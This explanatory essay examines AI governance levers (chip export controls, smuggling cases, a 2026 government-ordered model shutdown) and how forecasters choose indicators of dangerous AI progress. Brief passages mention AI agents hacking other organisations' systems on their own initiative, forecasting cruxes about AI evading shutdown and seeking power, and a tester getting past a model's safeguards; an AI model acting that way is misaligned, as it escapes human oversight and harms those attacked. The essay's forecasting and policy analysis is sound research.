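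A plan that relies on a government's legal power also needs officials who are willing to use it. The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) recounts that in December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, could sell its advanced H200 chips to China, which reversed years of policy. The government's legal power over those chips had not changed. Research on levers can establish that such power exists, but the plan also needs a forecast of whether officials will use it.

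### The argument for computing power

Research on levers has focused most on compute. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued that compute matters and that governments could control it, and Barnett and Scher later drew on this argument in similar terms. As evidence that compute matters, they noted that the amount used to train notable AI systems had been doubling about every six months, and that developers kept paying for more because it reliably produced better models. They argued that four properties of compute would allow governments to control it.

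| Property | Argument in 2024 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability | An AI supercomputer has tens of thousands of chips and can use as much power as tens of thousands of American homes | Inspectors miss large clusters or lose track of who has the chips |
| Excludability | Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it | Banned buyers obtain many chips, or get the benefits without them |
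| Quantifiability | Officials can count chips and measure their speed | The amount of compute stops indicating what an AI system can do |
| Concentrated supply | One company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips, using machines that only ASML makes | Makers beyond the reach of controls sell competitive chips |

Sastry and colleagues rated compute high on all four properties. They rated no other input to AI above medium on any property, and rated trained models high only on concentration. These ratings are their own judgement, but the reasoning behind them is sound. People can copy a published algorithm with almost no effort, as the US government learned when it failed to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s, but two people can't use the same capacity on a chip at the same time.

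They also listed ways the argument could fail, including hidden data centres, training spread over many sites, better algorithms and smuggling. Events in 2025 and 2026 provide evidence on several of these.

### Smuggled servers

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a senior vice president of the server maker Super Micro and two other men with conspiring to smuggle servers containing Nvidia chips to China. According to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), the indictment alleges that a company in Southeast Asia ordered $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million of them ended up in China. An FBI official said the men had staged fake equipment to pass inventory audits.

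Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports another case, the arrest of a company owner in California, and EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes five prosecutions involving relabelled goods and transit through Southeast Asia. One inspection involved 2,107 servers. At eight chips each, they would hold about 17,000 chips, nearly as many as the 20,000 in the supercomputer that Sastry and colleagues used as an example.

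Prosecutions are ambiguous evidence about detectability because they reveal only the smuggling that investigators found. Five cases could be nearly all the smuggling or a small fraction of it. Still, if the allegations are true, auditors inspected fake servers and took them for real ones. Large data centres remain detectable because they are still hard to build and power in secret, but officials have been much worse at keeping track of chips after the first sale.

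The smuggling is also evidence against excludability, but it isn't decisive. Smugglers have to pay middlemen and risk prison, and Nvidia says it provides no service or support for diverted servers. A ban that raises a rival's costs may still slow the rival down.

### Getting the benefits without the chips

Developers can also get some of the benefit of compute they never had through distillation, which means sending a stronger model a huge number of questions and training their own model on its answers. Anthropic has repeatedly warned that DeepSeek and other foreign companies do this to its models. Customs checks on chips can't prevent it.

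How much distillation helps is less clear. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought distillation from Anthropic's Claude was clearly part of the reason for the model's success but far from the whole reason. He gave more weight to its size, 2.8 trillion parameters. Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3* reports that the policy analyst Dean Ball also thought distillation couldn't explain the model's performance by itself. If they are right, Moonshot still needed a lot of chips. Excludability is the property that has held up worst, because rivals have found ways to get both chips and what the chips produce. But being cut off from chips still hinders them somewhat.

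The gap between open-weight and closed models gives a rough idea of how much. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. By 3 December 2026 it was about three months again, according to figures from the engineer Sebastian Raschka reported by HeadTopics. He found that a closed model had matched the best open-weight one 93 days earlier.

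The lag is longer for some skills. In October 2026, Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity. An earlier paper from Britain's AI Security Institute, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, reported four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* reports four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen.

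If chip controls greatly hindered Chinese companies, which make most of the strongest open-weight models, the lag should have grown as American companies bought more chips. The researcher Nathan Lambert, whom 4o4-ai quotes, found it "surprising" that it hadn't, given how much more compute the closed developers had. This is weak evidence against the second part of the lever claim, that the action changes its target, since without the controls there might have been no lag at all. If someone who believes in the controls had given a lag this short a 25% chance, and a sceptic had given it 50%, the result would favour the sceptic by only 2 to 1.

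A defender can fairly blame the smuggling, but only by also predicting how much the lag would grow once it stopped.

The lag also limits what a government can achieve by controlling closed models alone. If a government keeps a dangerous closed model off the market, an open-weight model with similar capabilities may be available a few months later. Software companies could still use a six-month delay to repair their products, so Uren (2026) went too far in arguing that open-weight progress had made the debate over restricting Anthropic's Mythos model moot. But the companies would have to work quickly. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned Firefox security fixes that users hadn't yet received into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

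A ban might buy even more time than the current lag suggests. Companies that distil closed models could no longer do so if those models were withdrawn, and would probably fall further behind.

### Compute after training

Governments that regulate AI by compute have mostly focused on the compute used in training, but developers can also improve a model's results by using more compute each time it answers. Sastry and colleagues noted that a smaller model can match a larger one by producing many answers and choosing the best. Mowshowitz observed that all of Kimi K3's benchmark scores came from its maximum effort setting, which typically used far more text than its rivals did in similar tests. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ greatly in what they can do, and a legal limit on training compute alone will not account for the difference.

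Running a strong model takes many chips too. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, an article in Tom's Hardware, describes a report in which Mozilla recommends at least 64 AI chips for serving Kimi K3, so most people who download the model can't run it. The best open model that fitted on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fitted on a single chip scored 23 points below. Even Moonshot, Kimi K3's developer, had to temporarily stop taking new subscribers.

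Computing power is still quantifiable in the sense that officials can count chips, and the count indicates how many copies of a powerful model somebody could run. But it is a weaker guide than it used to be to how capable the best copy is. A cap on chips could prevent a company from running a million AI agents without preventing a criminal group from renting 64 chips for a week.

The claim that chip supply is concentrated has held up best. People would hardly risk prison to ship Nvidia servers to China if buyers there could easily get something as good. That evidence is indirect, though, and the controls give China a strong reason to build its own industry. Sastry and colleagues mentioned an advanced Chinese-made chip in a Huawei phone as an early sign. A more direct test would be whether a Chinese company trains a leading model entirely on Chinese chips. Concentration among manufacturers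 also does little to control resellers, and the smuggling cases involve resellers.

The US government can make large AI projects more expensive and probably slower, and it can learn roughly where most of the compute is. It has not shown that it can keep a capability from a determined rival for more than some months, so the evidence does not support the stronger claim that governments can control AI through chips.

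### Whether researchers foresaw the June 2026 shutdown

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. The order was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser 2026), the public got Fable 5 back on 30 June.

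Researchers had been studying export controls for years. In *AI Policy Levers*, Fischer, Leung and colleagues (2021) ranked ten tools by how likely the US government was to use them on AI for national security. They placed export controls third, with the note "Further use likely", and named the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security among the decision-makers. They also explained the "deemed export" rule, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, and listed foreign AI researchers in the country among the people it could affect.

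The Institute for Law & AI's 2024 memo *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* came closer. It described the "is informed" letter, which lets the bureau immediately impose a licence requirement on one company, as it did with Nvidia in 2022. Anthropic received this kind of letter. The memo also discussed whether the bureau could stop a developer from releasing a model that would help terrorists make biological weapons, and described new uses of export controls to oversee AI as likely in the near future.

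However, both works mainly discussed things that move from one party to another, such as chips, code and model weights, while Commerce restricted the use of a service. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a prompt and gets a reply without ever seeing the weights, and that the bureau had treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The 2024 memo identified free speech as the primary legal problem. A lawsuit filed on 23 June raised a related argument, but much of the legal debate was about whether access is an export.

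The researchers deserve moderate credit. The Institute for Law & AI deliberately included unlikely tools, so listing export controls proves little by itself. But it ranked them second among eleven groups of legal powers, and a random ranking would put the right group in the top two only 18% of the time. Still, the government was already using export controls on AI chips, so predicting more of them wasn't difficult. Researchers had identified the actor, the law and the procedure, but not the target or the worldwide effect.

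Even this partial knowledge could have been useful. A planner at Anthropic who read the memo in 2024 could have asked whether the company could obey an order that applied only to foreigners. If the company had built a way to check users' nationality, Americans might have kept their access in June.

The planner would have learned less from the government's stated intentions. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) notes that an executive order issued shortly before the letter had explicitly barred mandatory licensing. Anyone who relied on the order would have been surprised within weeks, whereas the legal tool described in 2024 was still available.

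Commerce had the power in practice to order the shutdown, since Anthropic obeyed, but its legal authority to do so was doubtful. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law didn't cover it.

The effect on the target is disputed. The government said a tester had got past Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic said the tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. If Anthropic was right, attackers could have switched models, and the action would fail the second and third parts of the test.

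The shutdown had large side effects. CEPA, a policy institute, argued that it hurt the people who defend computer systems, angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors. Rozenshtein added that a ban on foreign employees could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. A narrower order might have had smaller side effects, but Rasser complains that the government has no standard process for choosing one.

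### Repairing a vague claim

The June order was at least specific enough to criticise. By contrast, the statement that "managing advanced AI will require international cooperation" names no actor, action or effect. If ten countries signed a treaty and it failed, a supporter could say they hadn't really cooperated. The statement may be a reasonable expression of hope, but it doesn't specify what anyone should do or what would show that it was wrong.

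One way to repair the claim is to use Sastry and colleagues' idea of an international AI chip registry. The claim might become: "The governments of the United States and Taiwan can require Nvidia and TSMC to record the owner and location of every advanced AI chip in a shared registry, which would let inspectors find any undeclared cluster of 10,000 chips or more."

Lawyers in both countries could check whether existing statutes allow this. Inspectors could test for evasion by trying to find 1,000 randomly chosen chips and checking that each one works and matches its serial number, since fake equipment has allegedly fooled auditors before. Companies could estimate the cost. Governments would also have to protect the registry from spies, a danger Sastry and colleagues raise about any collection of sensitive compute data. The claim still contains a forecast, because a registry that starts in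 2027 won't include older chips unless their owners declare them, and a dangerous model might someday need fewer than 10,000 chips.

The repaired claim implies a standard for how many chips inspectors must account for. If the registry covered a million chips and inspectors couldn't account for 10% of them, the missing chips would be enough for ten hidden clusters. Inspectors would have to account for more than 99% to rule out even one.

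## Indicators that would show which future is arriving

Officials who have a working policy tool, such as a registry that lets inspectors find hidden chips, still have to decide when to use it. They may be too late if they wait until AI has done serious harm, but they will soon lose public support if they act on every worrying headline. They need indicators that people can observe early enough to act on.

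### Six requirements

In an appendix to his 2018 agenda, Dafoe lists what he wants from the targets that AI forecasters try to predict. The list works equally well for indicators. A good target:

1. bears on an important achievement, such as an AI skill that would threaten many people's jobs or make cyberattacks much stronger;
2. is accurate, meaning that AI reaches it when the important event is happening or close, and otherwise doesn't;
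3. has clear wording and a publicly observable result;
4. has a fair chance of happening soon, ideally near 50%;
5. depends on the same causes as long-range outcomes, so that people who predict it well should also predict the distant future well;
6. adds information that the other targets don't provide.

For the third requirement, Dafoe borrows a test from Tetlock. A question passes if a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it means. "Will AI become dangerous by 2030?" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask what counts as dangerous.

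The fourth requirement is that forecasters can learn from the outcomes. If they choose ten unrelated targets that each have a 1% chance, there is a 90% chance that none happens and nobody learns much. This is awkward for officials, because the events they most want to be warned about are unlikely in any given year. Dafoe allows an unlikely event to be included if even one person gives it a moderate chance, since that person will learn something if it doesn't happen.

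The fifth indicator is the hardest to check. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-range questions was barely correlated with their views of long-run risk.

### Why most alarms could be false

Dafoe states the second requirement as a pair of conditions. If E is the important event, or its being close, and Y is AI reaching the target, then both of these should be near 1:

- P(Y given E), so that the indicator rarely misses a real event;
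- P(not Y given not E), so that it rarely gives a false alarm.

These conditions are harder to meet than they look. Suppose there is a 5% chance that some dangerous capability is close. An indicator detects it 90% of the time when it is close and gives a false alarm 10% of the time when it isn't. In 1,000 such situations, the capability would be close in 50, and the indicator would detect it in 45 of those. The other 950 would produce 95 false alarms. So only 45 of the 140 alarms, or 32%, would be correct.

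An indicator this unreliable can still be useful. Suppose the event is fast AI progress, and the officials in the earlier example must choose between waiting, building capacity and acting strongly. An alarm raises the chance of fast progress from 5%, where they should wait, to 32%, where they should build capacity, so it changes the right decision even though it is probably false. If there is no alarm, the chance falls to about 0.6% and they can wait with more confidence. But they would be foolish to treat an alarm as proof and act as strongly as possible.

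For an alarm to be right 90% of the time, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.5%. A second, independent indicator of the same quality would also help, because alarms from both would raise the chance of the event from 5% to 81%. Two coding tests are unlikely to be independent, though, because a company that trains its model for one will probably do better on the other. This is why Dafoe wants targets that cover different routes to the same event.

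The 5% starting point is itself a forecast. After the same alarm, someone who started at 0.5% should be at about 4%, and someone who started at 25% should be at 75%. Both estimates rise, but the gap between them grows from 24.5 to about 71 percentage points.

The opposite danger is that an event is close and nobody can tell. Dafoe mentions in a footnote that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. Wright was as well placed as anyone to notice the signs, yet the brothers flew two years later.

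### Measuring how much a question could teach

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, has tried to measure how informative an indicator would be before anyone knows the result. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, set out the method. A forecaster first estimates the probability of the outcome that matters most, U, which here is human extinction caused by AI by 2100. She then estimates how likely some earlier event c is, and what she would think about U if c happened. The value of information is the change she should expect in her own belief:

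value of information = P(c) × D(c) + P(not c) × D(not c).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For a yes-or-no outcome,

D(c) = P(U given c) × log₂[P(U given c) ÷ P(U)] + P(not U given c) × log₂[P(not U given c) ÷ P(not U)],

and D(not c) has the same form.

A companion study by the same institute, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, supplies an example, in which the outcome is a slightly broader "existential catastrophe". Someone puts the risk at 25% and thinks there is a 20% chance of some reassuring event. If it happens, she will lower her estimate to 6.2%. If it doesn't, she will raise it to 29.7%. The calculation goes like this:

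1. If the event happens, the change is worth 0.062 × log₂(0.062 ÷ 0.25) + 0.938 × log₂(0.938 ÷ 0.75) ≈ 0.178 bits.
2. If it doesn't happen, the same formula gives about 0.008 bits.
3. Weighted by their probabilities, these come to 0.2 × 0.178 + 0.8 × 0.008 ≈ 0.042 bits.
4. A crystal ball that revealed whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.811 bits, which is the entropy of a 25% chance. The event is worth 0.042 ÷ 0.811, or about 5% of that.

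The event would cut her estimate by three-quarters, but watching for it is worth only 5% as much as knowing the outcome for certain, because she thinks it probably won't happen and its absence would teach her little. It is still a respectable test of her view, since her numbers imply that it is about five times as likely if AI won't cause a catastrophe as if it will.

The measure has limitations. It records how much people expect to change their minds, and they could be wrong about that or change their minds for bad reasons. It also needs a single probability, which Lohn's *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* argues is often the wrong way to express ignorance. In Lohn's example, you know that at least one face of a die has a star and at most four do, so the probability of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. Similarly, a researcher might think the risk from AI could be anywhere from 1% to 40% and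 give 15% when pressed. A study that narrowed her range to 10–20% would have taught her a lot, but if she still gave 15%, the formula would give the study a value of zero.

### Asking experts what would change their minds

To find better questions, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. For each of several dates before 2100, interviewers asked for events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change the person's estimate of extinction risk. The team then turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough to settle later. One is whether by 2030 AI systems will be seriously restricting people's lives in some country, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for more than a year or by keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election.

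McCaslin and colleagues used ratings from eight skilled forecasters to compare 13 of the new questions with ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions that would be settled by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative. The most informative question overall, about AI causing large-scale deaths by 2050 without an effective response, was worth 6.3% as much as perfect foresight. The most informative popular question, about whether OpenAI would say it had solved the alignment of superintelligence, was worth 0.28%.

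The factor of nine probably overstates the method's advantage. The team chose most of the 13 questions partly because the same eight forecasters had scored them highly in an earlier round, when they spent about a minute rating each of the 75 questions. It chose the comparison questions for their popularity, and people who write popular questions usually aren't trying to inform forecasts about extinction. The averages also depended heavily on individual raters, and every question had at least one rater who would learn little or nothing from it. Still, the result supports the modest conclusion that people who want informative indicators should ask for them directly.

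### Two groups that looked for a test

In April and May 2023 the institute ran a more ambitious study, which Rosenberg and colleagues published in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. It brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to find cruxes that would be settled by 2030. Eleven were worried experts and eleven were sceptics, mostly superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, arguing online and talking on video calls, and the median sceptic put in 80 hours.

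At the end of the study, the median concerned participant gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, down from 25%. The study defined existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic moved from 0.10% to 0.12%. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

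The table shows the median answers to some of the proposed cruxes. Because they are medians, the numbers in a row may not be consistent with each other the way one person's answers would be.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Risk if it happens / if not: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Risk if it happens / if not: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
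| AI causes a major disaster, then a larger one within three years | 5% | 17% / 23.4% | 0.25% | 1.3% / 0.1% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% / 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.1% |

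The first row is the crux that Rosenberg and colleagues expect to bring the groups closest together. They illustrate it with a typical pair, a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%, who are 22.7 points apart. If evaluators found these abilities, the two would be 30.3 points apart. If evaluators didn't, they would be 19.2 apart. Averaging the pair's views gives about a 22% chance of the finding, so the gap they should expect in 2030 is

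0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points.

That is about one point less than in 2023. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale and put the reduction at 5.35%. Most of the reduction would come from the concerned participant becoming less worried if nothing was found.

The second row is stranger, because two AI disasters would make the sceptics much more worried but the concerned group slightly less worried than if there had been none. Perhaps the concerned group expects visible disasters to frighten governments into acting. But when the same group answered the same question in about ten minutes instead of an hour, its median after the disasters was 37% instead of 17%. If people's views of what an event would mean are this unstable, small differences in these numbers don't deserve much weight.

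### What a 5% crux says about testability

A critic could say the 5% confirms that arguments about AI catastrophe are untestable in practice. Two groups of informed people spent two months looking for a test that would settle the matter by 2030 and didn't find one.

However, part of the explanation is arithmetical. A person's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates she expects to hold later, so a sceptic at 0.1% can't think there is more than a 10% chance of moving to 1% on any question. The more confident people are, the less they can expect any evidence to move them, so a low expected change partly reflects their confidence. The sceptics would still multiply their estimate by ten if evaluators found the dangerous abilities, so checking for those abilities is a real test of their view, even though they expect it to pass.

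The two groups also agree on more than one would expect from their headline numbers. Both gave nearly a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, and the sceptics gave 30%. But Rosenberg and colleagues also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, and the median answer was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. Even with that four-century gap, the two groups could easily expect much the same from the next few years.

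Even that question is hard to settle. Commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt asked whether AI would count as having displaced humans if people followed the advice of AIs that served their interests. He also thought human extinction was perhaps one-fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general, so his answer to a question about extinction could make him look more optimistic than he is.

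For each group, the most informative question for 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether superforecasters would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more, and the concerned group's question is in the fourth row of the table. This makes sense if respected colleagues change their minds only for good reasons. But it makes a poor indicator for a government, because it leaves the question for someone else to answer. If every superforecaster waits to see what the others think, they could all be slow to react.

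The lack of agreement isn't unique to AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scientists who had run such projects with rivals in their own field. About 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and about 41% said it was complicated.

### The cruxes so far

Most of the questions won't be settled until 2030, but AI has already solved one of the famous mathematical problems on the list, which consisted of the Collatz conjecture, the unsolved Hilbert problems and the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow in September 2026 qualifies. The sceptics had given this twice the probability that the concerned group had, so they did better on the crux that looked most like a test of AI's abilities.

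Yet the result, though remarkable in the history of AI, should hardly change either group's view, because neither had thought that solving hard mathematics was what made AI dangerous or safe. By their own account, the sceptics would go from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group would be slightly less worried than without the result. The question had a small negative value for bringing the groups together.

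Another question asks whether in 2030 an AI will beat the median forecast of ten superforecasters on 100 questions. A yes looks likely, since bots and professionals nearly tied in the summer of 2026. The answer wouldn't matter much either, because the concerned group's forecast would be 26% if it happened and 21% if it didn't.

The more important questions are harder to judge. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents hacked other organisations' systems are relevant to the first row of the table but don't settle it, because an evaluator has to conclude that AI can do all three things in realistic conditions. The incidents are more relevant to whether developers will try to disable an AI that cost at least $10 million after it seeks power, because the qualifying behaviour includes hacking on its own initiative. Whoever settles that question may have to decide whether stopping a test run counts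 as disabling the system.

Alex Lawsen, who commented on the study, foresaw this kind of problem. If the indicator is "an AI resists shutdown", someone who expects dangerous AI will imagine a system that resists a powerful government, while a sceptic will imagine a harmless incident that technically fits the wording. Both may honestly predict how they would react and then find that the actual event isn't the one they had in mind.

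### Triggers and promises

A trigger is useful only if somebody has promised to respond to it. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky proposed that AI developers and governments promise what they will do if AI gains a given ability. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure users couldn't easily get that help. People who disagree about when AI will have this ability can still agree on the promise, because it requires little if the ability never appears.

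Several AI companies have written such promises into their safety frameworks. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter security and stronger safeguards against helping people make weapons. The company hadn't established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, but couldn't rule that out. In effect it accepted a higher risk of a false alarm to reduce the risk of a miss, which is reasonable when the response is not very burdensome.

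Promises to stop have been less durable. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed it to pausing if its models became dangerous before its safeguards were ready. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the commitment to hold back regardless of what its rivals did. OpenAI had already said in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

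A company's promise that "if the model is dangerous, we will pause" is also a conditional prediction about its own behaviour, and a planner who relied on it in 2023 would have been relying on something the company could rewrite. Companies have a reason to keep that freedom, since a pause by one careful developer might only let a careless one take the lead. A planner should have more confidence in a trigger if someone other than the company decides whether it has been met, and if changing it takes longer than the danger takes to arrive.

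It can be unclear whether a trigger has fired even when it is written down. A 2025 version of Anthropic's policy included a threshold for AI causing a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, meaning roughly two years of progress at the 2018–2024 average rate in a single year. METR's estimate in November 2026 that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its earlier rate seems to meet that threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as thinking that the threshold had apparently been crossed.

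However, METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, not with 2018–2024. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true rate could be 1.3 to 3 times the earlier one. METR also thought its index might overstate the improvement, because it covers tasks that are easy to check, or understate what would follow if AI took over more of the research.

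Outsiders can do little to resolve this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and it used that right to cut most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying the details could speed up other developers. The public has to trust METR's judgement, so the indicator fails Dafoe's requirement that people be able to observe the result. Mowshowitz adds that someone who looked only at released models could still have argued that, apart from one jump, progress hadn't sped up. The acceleration was clear only when unreleased models were included. A government that monitors public releases may therefore be watching an indicator that lags behind events inside the companies.

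### How a good measurement wears out

METR's best-known indicator is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that an AI model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains why METR invented it. AI models kept learning to ace each benchmark soon after researchers introduced it, and their scores couldn't be compared with scores on the next one. By timing people, METR put tasks of very different difficulty on one scale, from software jobs that take a person a second to research problems that take experts eight hours. This gave forecasters a single trend to extend.

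METR then had the same problem. In February 2026 it estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that the model could solve some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR could no longer put a firm upper limit on the model's ability. When two models both solve nearly every task, their scores can't show whether one is ten times as capable as the other.

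METR added harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

At that speed, the horizon would grow about 100-fold during the two years that inspectors in the earlier example needed to install monitoring equipment. A government that thought AI would be dangerous at 1,000 hours would have to start installing at 10. Claude Opus 4.6 may have passed 10 hours in February 2026, or it may have reached only half that. The agreement therefore needs to state whether the trigger is METR's central estimate or one end of the range. Such an early trigger will also produce many false alarms, because the trend could slow or stop before it reaches 1,000 hours.

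An indicator can also become less reliable when it attracts attention, even if nobody cheats. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to beat each other's time-horizon scores, and investors study the chart for signs of whether the boom will last. Dafoe warned in 2018 that a target becomes a noisy indicator if it takes on symbolic importance and researchers concentrate on it. If competition over the score raised the false-alarm rate in the earlier example from 10% to 50%, the chance that an alarm was real would fall from 32% to 9%.

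Another weakness is that the tasks are tidy, which Naam attributes to the need to grade answers mechanically. Lee notes that in real workplaces, goals change during a project and colleagues may disagree about whether the finished work is good. A rising time horizon is strong evidence that AI is getting better at well-defined tasks, but weaker evidence about the rest of a researcher's job.

METR has responded partly by trying other measurements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which a human and an AI would achieve the same improvement. The AI would achieve more than the human on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. A further 1% improvement cost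 about $2,500 in human labour. Six AI models, each allowed to spend up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300. Two of them, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, seemed to make progress, but METR checked and found that their apparent gains were random noise.

This indicator is closer to measuring whether AI can do AI research economically, which is what people want to know, and it has no obvious maximum score. But it comes from one heavily optimised contest, and newer models could already have made the result obsolete.

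In a trial from July 2025, METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks from their own open-source projects and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

The trial was careful, but its main result was out of date within months because it applied to the tools of early 2025. When METR tried to repeat the trial, recruitment was harder because AI had improved and many programmers didn't want to work without it. Some also held back the tasks on which they most wanted AI's help. In February 2026, METR reported that programmers from the first trial now seemed about 18% faster with AI, though the range of uncertainty included no effect. It decided to redesign the experiment.

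The finding that people misjudge their own speed has held up better. In October 2026 Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that its latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into their answers and partly because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

### The canaries of 2021

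Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed another kind of indicator in *Artificial Canaries* (2021). They suggested asking experts which milestones AI would have to reach, then diagramming how those milestones depend on one another. A canary, named after the birds that miners used to detect bad air, is a milestone that many later ones depend on, so reaching it should mean that faster progress is coming. Their examples for human-level AI included "flexible memory", the ability to store knowledge and reuse it in new situations, and "symbol-like representations", which are roughly abstract concepts that a system can recombine.

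The idea has an advantage over extending a trend because it rests on a theory of why progress would speed up. Five years later, though, it is hard to say whether AI has reached the canaries. AI agents keep notes, carry information through tasks that take a day or more and write long mathematical proofs, so someone from 2021 might conclude that AI had gained both flexible memory and symbol-like reasoning. A sceptic could answer that looking things up in notes isn't flexible memory, and that nobody has shown that the models reason with anything like symbols. If the sceptic is right, AI became very capable without reaching the milestones that were supposed to come first, so the canaries failed as indicators. Otherwise, AI reached those milestones without triggering a warning.

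Cremer and Whittlestone also used the method to look for early signs of harm from language models. Such signs can be false alarms. Models learned to write fluent text in huge quantities, but the surge of propaganda was smaller than Kokotajlo had expected.

The problem with "flexible memory" as an indicator is mainly that the term is too vague for even a clairvoyant to say whether AI has it. A more useful version would have named a test, such as whether a system told on Monday about a change in a company's rules applies it correctly to an unrelated job on Friday, in 95 of 100 trials. Researchers could have run that test every year since 2021, and would now know when AI passed it and whether progress sped up afterwards.

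## Judging a research agenda as a whole

Cremer and Whittlestone defined their canaries too vaguely for anyone to say whether AI has reached them, but that doesn't mean they were wrong to look for early warnings. People can sensibly work on a question long before they have a good answer. If a critic shows that most of an agenda's claims are untested, readers have a reason not to believe them yet, but it takes different evidence to show that people should stop working on the agenda.

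### Accepting a claim and pursuing a question

In 1977, six years before he attacked the search for a line between science and pseudo-science, Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it. Enno Fischer explains in *Scientific Promise* (2026) that, in Laudan's sense, scientists who accept a theory treat it as if it were true, while those who pursue it only work on it. Scientists often pursue theories that have less support than their rivals, and they have to, because almost every new theory starts out that way. When Barry Marshall and Robert Warren proposed that bacteria cause peptic ulcers, most research favoured acid as the cause. Researchers had good reason to test the new theory even though doctors had little reason to accept it.

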